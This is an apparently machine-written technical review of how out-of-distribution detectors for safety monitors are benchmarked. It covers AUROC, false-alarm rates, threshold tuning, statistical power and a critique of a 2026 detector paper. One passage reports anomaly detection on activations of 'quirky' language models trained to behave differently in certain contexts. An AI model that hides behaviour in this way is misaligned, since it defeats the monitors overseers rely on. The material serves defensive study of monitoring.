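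Modelling the training data directly does not remove the problem. Suppose ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A detector that flags values with low probability under the true ID distribution has an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes the model fit the ID data very badly but raises the detector's AUROC to 92.1%. This is because the model now assigns lower probability to larger values, and the OOD values tend to be larger.

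These results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that detectors usually fail. On strong networks, several detectors reach AUROCs above 95% on many OOD sets, so features learned for classification often separate new classes well. The critique matters most for a monitor that must handle inputs unlike any in its tests.

### Known classes with an unfamiliar appearance

The full-spectrum version of OpenOOD v1.5 includes covariate-shifted ID images to test whether detectors respond to appearance instead of class. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods is more than ten points lower in this version than in the standard one. The ranking can also change, for example among three of the methods.

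| Method | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |

The order of the three is reversed on the near-OOD sets. MOS, which groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, drops the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Zhang and colleagues consider the general decline harmful because a system usually withholds its answer when the detector flags an image. If the detector rejects every blurry dog, it makes no difference that the classifier has learned to recognise them.

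The full-spectrum score also has a weakness as a measure of safety, because it counts flags on ID images as false alarms even when the classifier mislabels those images. The classifier labels only 54.35% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76.18% of the standard set, so part of the fall in AUROC may come from useful warnings.

Some safety engineers would flag an unfamiliar input even when the model is right. A developer's evidence of safety covers only the conditions the system was designed and tested for, called its operational design domain. A correct answer outside that domain may be luck, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety guarantees no longer hold there.

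Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this precaution in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of aircraft landing. They trained a small object detector to find the runway in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of runways absent from its training data, with and without added corruption. Their OOD monitor uses only the image, checking whether its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges are within the usual range for the training images. A separate error monitor checks whether the model's internal values resemble those from correct detections.

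With medium fog, the model failed on 26.1% of the images. The OOD monitor caught 76% of these failures and the error monitor only 22%. Under the heaviest noise, the model failed on 81.6% of the images. The error monitor caught 6% of these failures, while the OOD monitor rejected every image. A monitor that relies on the model's internal values can fail along with the model, which is a good reason to have one that doesn't rely on those values.

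In medium fog, however, the OOD monitor also rejected many images that the model had handled correctly, and these made up 58.7% of all images. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions should be rare. Their specification also limits the system to clear daylight without fog, so by that standard these rejections are correct.

The dispute is therefore mostly about covariate shift, since a classifier can never be right about an image from a new class. The dispute also affects how to judge the detectors in image benchmarks. Dario and colleagues classify MSP, energy and Mahalanobis as error monitors because these methods use the model's outputs or features. They say developers should always assess such methods by whether the model's predictions were correct.

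### False alarms, misses and the worst case

A monitor's workload depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a monitor catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of normal inputs. It raises 80 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 63 is true. In general, if a share π of inputs are OOD and the monitor flags a share t of them and a share a of the rest, the share of alarms that are true is

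πt / [πt + (1 − π)a]

Catching all 100 OOD inputs would improve the ratio only to one in 51. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% while still catching 80 would improve it to almost one in two. AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on π, so a better score on either does not show whether people could keep up with the alarms. FPR@95 also fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, which may be far higher than a system with rare OOD inputs can tolerate.

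Some of the 4,995 false alarms may still be useful. If the classifier is 93% accurate on normal inputs, it mislabels 6,993 of them. If the monitor flags 30% of those errors, then 2,098 of the false alarms are for inputs the classifier mislabeled, and the share of useful alarms rises from 1.6% to 43%. Two detectors with the same AUROC could differ greatly in how many of the classifier's errors they flag.

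A detector's rank also doesn't show how many OOD inputs it accepts. The monitor in the example misses 20, and the best available detector may do much worse. Across 14 ImageNet-1K networks, Li, Lu and colleagues found that the common logit-based methods accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the usual threshold. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the top-ranked detector for EVA02-L accepted 65%.

An average over test sets can hide an even weaker result on one of them. In the landing study, the OOD monitor caught an average of 75% of the model's failures across 15 combinations of corruption and severity. It caught all of them under heavy brightness and every level of noise, but only 16% under medium frosted blur, so the average doesn't show how well the monitor would work where that blur is the likely hazard.

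### Thresholds chosen before the shift is known

A high AUROC shows that good thresholds may exist, but someone still has to find one. Dang and colleagues tested how much this depends on knowing the threat in advance. They used the same three ID datasets, two networks and nine kinds of threat per dataset as Guérin and colleagues, with four monitors: Mahalanobis, Outside-the-Box, MSP and energy. That made 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor. They chose each threshold on one of four tuning sets:

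- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the coming threat
- ID images and examples of the eight other threats
- ID images and examples of all nine threats

They then measured how well the monitor separated correct from incorrect predictions on fresh ID images and the coming threat. One of their tuning goals was the geometric mean of recall and specificity:

g = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct predictions accepted)

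Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on ID images and the threat the monitor would later face. Adding the eight other threats did not make up for leaving that one out. When that threat was unknown, the best approach was to use ID images alone, including those the classifier got wrong, and to maximise g. Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats spread the scores too widely, because some are easy for the classifier and others cause errors through almost invisible changes.

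The usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions also did worse than maximising g on both balanced measures, F1 and g itself. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The choice of tuning goal can also cause worse failures. Before Dang and colleagues corrected for the unequal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, maximising F1 led the monitor to reject every test image in 116 of 864 experiments.

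Their statistical tests show that not knowing the threat consistently lowers performance, but not by how many points. A smaller experiment by Li, Sha and colleagues gives one example. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 and then applied them to CIFAR-100 mixed with MNIST digits.

| Score used | F1 with thresholds from CIFAR-10 | Best possible F1 on MNIST |
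|---|---|---|
| MSP only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The three options kept the same order, but in this case setting the thresholds well mattered more than having the better detector. Using thresholds from the wrong OOD data lowered the result for the pair of scores by 5.9 points, which is more than the 1.6 points by which the pair beat ReAct when both had their best settings. The MSP threshold chosen in advance was 0.927, while the best one for MNIST was 0.371.

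### What safety assurance asks for

Safety engineers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers derive requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole system. For instance, they base a pedestrian detector's requirements on how its failures could contribute to an accident. A benchmark rank alone cannot show that an out-of-distribution detector meets such a requirement, because it is relative to other detectors, not to a tolerable level of risk.

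The safety case also has to describe the operating environment. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the model may not have learned it. A benchmark could count both signs as OOD, but the system is supposed to handle only the European one.

Hodge and colleagues require independent testers to examine the model before deployment, including at the limits of its performance. After deployment, the system must keep checking that the assumptions in its safety case still hold and record any violations. The developers also need a plan for each alert that sets out the immediate action, an assessment of its effects and the steps to fix the cause. In a landing aircraft, rejecting an image is useful only if the crew or another system can take over in time.

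Dario and colleagues replace AUROC with three measures that reflect these concerns more closely. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer. Availability cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects its answer. Their results on images without added corruption include a third monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach path.

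| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The error monitor ranks last of the three by safety gain alone. It compares much better when unnecessary rejections are also counted, because it catches almost as many failures as the OOD monitor while making less than half as many. The OOD monitor catches far more failures in heavy fog or noise, which is a reason to use both in a landing system.

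Together the three monitors catch 48% of the model's failures, but they also reject 39% of the images it handled correctly. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system. These were simple monitors tested on synthetic images, and better monitors might do well enough. Their developers would have to report both the remaining hazard and the lost availability in the intended conditions to show that.

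### Evidence from language models

Anomaly detectors can also monitor a language model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests this on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for others. Across datasets, results from the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 when both used activations, but only at 0.60 when the local outlier factor used attributions, which estimate how much each internal component contributes to the output.

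A high correlation of this kind can occur even when the detectors change order from task to task. Suppose detector A scores 60, 70, 80 and 90 on four tasks and detector B scores 61, 69, 81 and 89. The correlation is above 0.99, but the lead changes with every task. The local outlier factor has a higher mean AUROC than Mahalanobis in two sets of results (84.6% against 81.6%, and 76.2% against 74.1%). These averages could come from a steady lead or from frequent reversals, so it remains unclear whether the ranking on one language task predicts the ranking on the next.

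Li, Lu and colleagues ran a small test on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, uncertainty-based detectors accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples is a failure only if the monitor should flag a change of source. The same ambiguity arises with covariate-shifted images.

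The arithmetic of rare events and false alarms is the same for language models, and so is the need to choose a threshold before the threat is known. The image rankings are much harder to transfer because most of them rely on a fixed list of classes, which a model that writes free text does not have. Its uncertainty about the next word may only mean that several wordings are equally good.

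## How to build a benchmark whose single result can be trusted

A benchmark helps someone choose a safety monitor only if its result predicts performance on images outside the benchmark. A ranking is trustworthy if it would hold on new datasets from a stated population of shifts. For two detectors A and B, let Δ(d) be A's AUROC minus B's on dataset d, averaged over many retrainings of the classifier. "A is better than B" then means that the average of Δ(d) over the population is above zero. A benchmark supports this claim if the measured average is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of datasets and training runs.

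### Naming the population and sampling from it

The designer first states the ID classes, the family of classifiers, the source of the OOD images and how those images differ from the ID ones. "Natural images outside ImageNet-1K" is too vague a description because nobody could list the datasets that fit it. "Public collections of wildlife photographs, limited to species outside ImageNet-1K" is narrow enough to list, and it clearly excludes camera faults.

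The designer then sorts the listed datasets into groups that may favour different detectors, such as close relatives of the ID classes and unrelated objects, and draws datasets at random from each group. Each group's weight in the final average should match its expected share of real inputs. Collections that reuse the same images or come from the same website count as one dataset, and someone has to check the images for ID objects before adding them to the benchmark.

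In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured how much a ranking can depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. They ranked more than 55 models by average score on each possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, which has eight language-understanding tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

They found similar disagreement in other fields. On VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image tasks, they compared the ranking of 32 models on each task with the ranking by overall score. Kendall's τ averaged about 0.60, which means that the two rankings ordered about one pair of models in five differently, and it was negative for some tasks. For seven reinforcement-learning methods, the average was about 0.49 on Atari games and 0.54 on control tasks. These values slightly overstate the agreement because each task also contributes to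 the overall score.

The same test works for OOD detection. Yahiaoui and colleagues list near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs for 11 established detectors on the four OpenOOD ID datasets. That makes eight results per detector, and again 70 ways to choose four of them. SCALE has the highest average over all eight, by 1.0 point.

| Detector | Times ranked first in 70 choices |
|---|---|
| SCALE | 43 |
| KNN | 17 |
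| Relative Mahalanobis | 8 |
| ViM | 2 |

A paper that reported only four of these results could therefore have named any of four detectors as the best, depending on which four it chose. Most of the reversals come from CIFAR-10. SCALE ranks first in all 15 sets of four results that leave out both CIFAR-10 results, but in only one of the 15 sets that include both.

### How many datasets and training runs

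Suppose A leads B by 1.5 AUROC points on average over the population. The lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points. On any one dataset, it also varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently of the other datasets. With D datasets and m seeds for each, the standard error of the measured lead is

SE = √[(4² + 1²/m) / D]

Four datasets with three seeds each give a standard error of √(16.33/4), or about 2.0 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, B would appear better in about 23% of such benchmarks. Forty datasets with one seed each give a standard error of √(17/40), or about 0.65 points, and B would appear better in only about 1% of them.

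The larger design uses 40 runs instead of 12, but most of the improvement comes from spreading the runs over more datasets. Running one seed on each of 12 datasets still takes only 12 runs, but it lowers the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.2.

For a 95% interval around a measured lead of 1.5 points to exclude zero, the standard error must be below 1.5/1.96, or 0.77 points. With three seeds this takes

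D > 1.96² × 16.33 / 1.5² = 27.9

or 28 datasets. With one seed it takes 30, so tripling the number of runs per dataset saves only two datasets.

Even with 28 datasets, a benchmark would fail to confirm a true lead of 1.5 points about half the time, because the measured lead would be smaller than that and the interval would include zero. An 80% chance of confirming it would take 57 datasets.

An average lead is also a weak guide to which detector will do better on any single dataset. With these numbers, A would beat B on about 65% of new datasets. A user who expects one particular kind of OOD image needs results for that kind, even if the average lead is secure.

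The calculation changes if seed effects are shared across datasets, as they often are when a benchmark tests the same trained classifier on every OOD dataset. If the seed effect is the same on every dataset, the formula becomes

SE = √(4²/D + 1²/m)

Adding datasets now reduces only the first term. With one seed, the standard error stays above 1 point even with unlimited datasets, so a lead of 1.5 points can never be significant.

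| Seeds | Datasets needed, independent seed effects | Datasets needed, shared seed effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | no number is enough |
| 3 | 28 | 64 |
| 5 | 28 | 42 |
| 10 | 28 | 33 |

Real seed effects probably lie between these extremes. The same reasoning applies to the choice of network. A benchmark that tests one ResNet-50 on 100 datasets supports a claim about that network, but not about ImageNet classifiers in general. Supporting a broader claim requires testing several architectures and training recipes that users are likely to deploy.

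Grouping the datasets can reduce how many you need. Suppose half the population is near-OOD, where A trails by 1.5 points on average, and half is far-OOD, where A leads by 4.5. The overall lead is still 1.5 points. The difference between the groups accounts for 9 of the 16 units of variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 2.6 points within each group. With three seeds and independent seed effects, 14 datasets are now enough, seven from each group. The separate averages are also more useful than the overall one, because they show that B is better on near-OOD images.

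### Choosing a small subset that preserves a ranking

Running every detector on 28 or more datasets takes a lot of computation. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested whether a few well-chosen datasets can reproduce the ranking from a large benchmark. They described each dataset by a list of numbers computed without running the competing models. Their simplest method, farthest-first selection, starts with the most unusual dataset. It then repeatedly adds the dataset farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen, so that the subset covers the whole range of datasets.

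On a benchmark of 35 methods for classifying time series, the paper's best approach needed only five of the 112 datasets to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. The next table shows how many datasets are typically needed for a correlation of 0.90. In the stricter column, the low end of the 95% confidence interval must also reach 0.90.

| Benchmark | Datasets available | Needed on average | Needed under the stricter rule |
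|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 15 | more than 20 |

Choosing datasets at random worked fairly well. For subsets of two to 20 time-series datasets, it gave an average correlation of about 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the best selection method. For recommender systems, no method gave a higher correlation than random choice.

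Gusev and Zaytsev used simulated data to show why the benefit varies. Compared with random choice, farthest-first selection cut the average error in the models' ranks by almost half when the descriptions reflected what made the models rank differently, but by only 6% when unrelated noise dominated the descriptions.

A subset can also preserve the general order but fail to keep the best model in first place. On the language tasks, the selection method with the highest correlation did worse than random choice on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that rewards keeping the best model near the top. Anyone choosing a single detector should therefore check the top of the ranking separately.

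In OOD detection, this approach could reduce the computation needed to run a large benchmark, but someone would first have to build the benchmark and run many detectors on it. Gusev and Zaytsev recommend their protocol for benchmarks with more than 50 tasks, while the broadest ImageNet comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues has 15 OOD test sets. Useful descriptions of the test sets might include image resolution and distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space, but researchers would have to test whether these track detector rankings. A subset chosen for diversity is not a random sample, so the standard errors above do not apply to it.

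### Separate shifts for tuning and testing

Many detectors have settings or thresholds that someone must tune on OOD examples. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test called OD-test that uses one outlier dataset for tuning and a different one for scoring. For MSP, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the ID training images.
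2. Choose the threshold that best separates held-out ID images from a first outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID images and a second outlier dataset, giving the two groups equal weight.

The test repeats these steps for every compatible combination and averages the results. Shafaei and colleagues used six ID datasets, from MNIST digits to Tiny ImageNet, with the other datasets and two kinds of random noise as outliers. This gave 308 combinations of three datasets, which they compared with the 46 pairs available when tuning and testing use the same outliers.

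A network trained to separate ID images from one outlier dataset was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets. On a third dataset, its accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. ODIN was the best method on larger images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy.

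The networks are old, and the 308 combinations reuse the same few datasets, so they are far from 308 independent tests. But *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* found the same problem in 2026. It compared the usual protocol, which holds back images from each OOD dataset, with one that holds back whole datasets. Across a series of ways to fit a detector, the score under the usual protocol rose, but the score on unseen datasets did not. Most of the reported gain came from knowing which dataset would appear in the test.

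OpenOOD v1.5 only partly meets the stricter standard, because some of its tuning and test images come from the same collections. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* found no inflation in results from using the designated validation data to choose a single constant. The overlap therefore matters most for detectors that fit many parameters. Similarly, *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* found that a method of tuning on the classifier's own training data consistently helped detectors with many parameters but made little difference to those with few.

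A benchmark that adopted OD-test would rotate the OOD datasets between tuning and testing, and report how much each detector's performance drops on a dataset it wasn't tuned on. It would also test each detector's threshold, which AUROC doesn't evaluate.

Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the most varied outliers available, but in later experiments by Dang and colleagues, thresholds tuned on eight other threats did worse than thresholds tuned on ID images alone. The two results do not directly conflict, because Dang and colleagues included adversarial attacks among the threats and required the monitors to catch the classifier's errors. A benchmark can include both kinds of tuning and measure which transfers better.

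### Fixing the metric and threshold in advance

A benchmark's designer has to choose the metric before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward can change which detector wins. The metric should match how the detector will be used. If people can review only 1% of inputs, for example, the benchmark should compare detectors at thresholds that flag about 1% of ordinary inputs.

The threshold also needs its own data. Benchmarks usually set the FPR@95 threshold on the same ID images they use for evaluation, which a deployed system cannot do. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), a study of detectors built on vision–language models, instead set aside 1,000 ID training images for calibrating the scores and another 1,000 for choosing the threshold, and kept all the official test images for evaluation. When a threshold is chosen on 1,000 images to accept 95% of ID inputs, the share it actually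 accepts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The benchmark should include that uncertainty in its results, because users will face it too.

### Publishing uncertainty and holding datasets back

Dehghani and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's designers specify the statistical test, the number of repeated runs and the significance level. The right test depends on the claim. To show that one detector is better than another on average, an analyst can treat each dataset's result as one observation and use a test such as Wilcoxon's. To show that it is better on every dataset, the analyst has to test each dataset separately and correct for the number of tests.

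The benchmark should also publish the result of every run on every dataset, so that other researchers can compare A and B run by run.

The last step is to test the finished ranking on datasets that played no part in developing the detectors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* counts only two of its own checks as tests of this kind. The researchers fixed the choice of images in advance, which kept test images out of the tuning, but they had already worked with most of the tasks.

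Dehghani and colleagues suggest withholding test data, limiting how often anyone can submit a method, and regularly adding new data. They also discuss evidence that the danger of overfitting to a reused test set can be small. When Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, accuracies fell but the classifiers kept nearly the same order. But their process was designed to match the original test set. A trustworthy OOD ranking must also hold when the dataset changes, which is a harder test.

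A small sample of held-back datasets cannot settle a close ranking. In the earlier example with three seeds and independent seed effects, ten new datasets would put A ahead about 88% of the time. If A and B were equally good, A would come out ahead half the time. Testing on held-back datasets is better for detecting a large lead that depended on familiar test sets.

### Whether unknown anomalies make a ranking impossible

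The inputs that a safety monitor most needs to catch may be ones that nobody has imagined. No designer can sample from them, and no detector can be the best for all of them. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the basic reason. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for an input x is the ratio

S(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

The numerator is the probability density of the OOD inputs, so the best score changes whenever the OOD inputs change.

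In the earlier example with normal distributions, where ID values average 0 and OOD values 2, the best detector treats larger values as more anomalous and has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the OOD mean is −2 instead, the same detector scores 7.9%. A detector that uses only the distance from 0 scores 85.5% in both cases. It is safer when the direction of the shift is unknown, but a detector that assumes the correct direction scores higher.

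*GradPCA* (2025) proves that every detector does no better than guessing on some OOD distribution. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID inputs. An opponent can choose OOD inputs so that the detector flags at most 5% of them too. Its accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs is then at most (95% + 5%)/2, or 50%. The proof allows OOD inputs that look exactly like ID ones, which no method could separate, so it has little bearing on realistic cases.

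In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when a detector can be learned from ID data alone. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as the number of training images grows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They prove that this is impossible if the distributions in any of those pairs overlap, and it can be impossible even when none do. They also find conditions under which detection is learnable, including some cases where OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both class and style. They conclude that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

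*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result. Even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, a finite set of training images is compatible with infinitely many ID distributions. A gap between two training images could belong to the ID data or contain OOD inputs, and it is impossible to tell which from the training images.

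The problem can be solved with an additional assumption, that every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. A nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed threshold can then accept everything within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID data also lie in a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the required number of training images can be set in advance.

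Real images may not satisfy that assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri give ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example of separated data, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they checked.

In anomaly detection, *No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that the more attributes a representation captures, the worse it becomes at revealing an anomaly in any one of them. A detector therefore needs some prior assumption about the anomalies it should find.

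These results refute the claim that a detector is best for unknown inputs in general, but not claims limited to named shifts. For example, detector A can have a higher average AUROC than detector B on wildlife photographs of species outside ImageNet, even if B is better on damaged images. The designer does not need to know every future image to make such a claim, because a random sample of wildlife collections can support a conclusion about the full set of collections from which it was drawn.

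*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that sorts OOD inputs into named types, such as added noise, changed contrast and unseen objects, and reports a separate result for each. Users can also tune a detector for chosen types while requiring a minimum accuracy on ID images. The validation images used for tuning are separate from the test images.

In one demonstration on a small network for handwritten digits, GradNorm had the best AUROC of 19 monitors on images with added noise, at 89%. On images with inverted colours it scored 0%, while both versions of Mahalanobis scored 100%. Averaging over the two types of image would have hidden GradNorm's complete failure on inverted colours. Digits are much simpler than photographs, so the size of the contrast may not carry over, but reporting each type separately would suit any image benchmark.

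If a benchmark's claim is limited to named shifts, its ranking is not evidence that a detector will catch other shifts. A developer worried about those needs other protection, such as limits on where the system may operate.

### A checklist applied to one 2026 paper

The checklist below follows the steps of building a benchmark in order. The second column applies it to the evaluation of BBAS, a detector by Yahiaoui and colleagues that either counts the network activations that fall outside their training ranges or measures how far outside they fall.

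| Question | Evaluation of BBAS |
|---|---|
| Does the paper name the shifts and models that its claim covers? | Partly. It separates near-OOD from far-OOD and uses ResNets and two transformers. |
| Are there enough independent datasets? | No. There are four ID datasets, and the two ImageNet benchmarks share their OOD test sets. |
| Has someone checked the test images for ID objects? | Partly. NINCO is clean, but SSB-hard is not. |
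| Did the settings come from shifts outside the test? | Not entirely. The paper uses no validation data and bases at least one choice partly on test results. |
| Do the results cover several networks and training runs? | Partly. The main tables show no variation between runs. |
| Does the comparison include the strongest rivals? | Partly. SCALE appears for ResNets, but the main tables omit Mahalanobis++. |
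| Do the metric and threshold match the monitor's job? | No. The paper reports AUROC and FPR@95, with no threshold chosen in advance. |
| Is the lead larger than its uncertainty? | On some benchmarks, but not on average. |
| Did the ranking hold on datasets kept back from development? | The paper reports no such test. |

Yahiaoui and colleagues say their settings have little effect, so they did not need OpenOOD's validation data for tuning. But on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, the choice of network layers changed AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0%. From the same comparison, they conclude that shallower layers add noise, and they use the last two convolutional layers for the CIFAR datasets. They do not explain why the ImageNet results use only one. Three layers would have given higher far-OOD scores on both CIFAR datasets, so they do not seem to have simply picked the best test result.

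The aggregated version of BBAS that counts violations averages 88.2% AUROC over the eight near-OOD and far-OOD results, compared with 86.3% for SCALE, the best of the established methods. Its lead on each ID dataset is calculated from the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD results.

| ID dataset | Lead of BBAS over SCALE |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +7.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +3.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | −0.2 |
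| ImageNet-1K | −2.1 |

As in the worked example, the average lead is 1.95 points and the standard deviation across datasets is 4.0. With four datasets, the standard error is 2.0 points. The 95% interval runs from −4.4 to 8.3 points after allowing for the standard deviation being estimated from so few datasets. Even this interval is optimistic, because the datasets are not independent and the comparison uses the best of BBAS's four versions.

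Some narrower claims are better supported. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, the same version leads the best established method by 5.7 points. In the paper's comparison of settings, the basic version has a standard deviation of only 0.66 points on those sets, so the lead probably isn't due only to chance in training. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, however, the best version leads KNN by 0.12 points, which is too little to show which is better.

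The transformer results are a partial test of BBAS on new networks. With most settings unchanged, BBAS beats the other listed methods on near-OOD images by 2.2 points on ViT-B/16 and 4.1 on Swin-T. The results don't test it on new shifts, because the OOD images are the same as before.

Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that no method wins on every dataset and network. Their results give a user of a similar CIFAR-100 classifier good reason to try BBAS for detecting images plainly different from the training data. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, SCALE looks like the better choice from the same tables.
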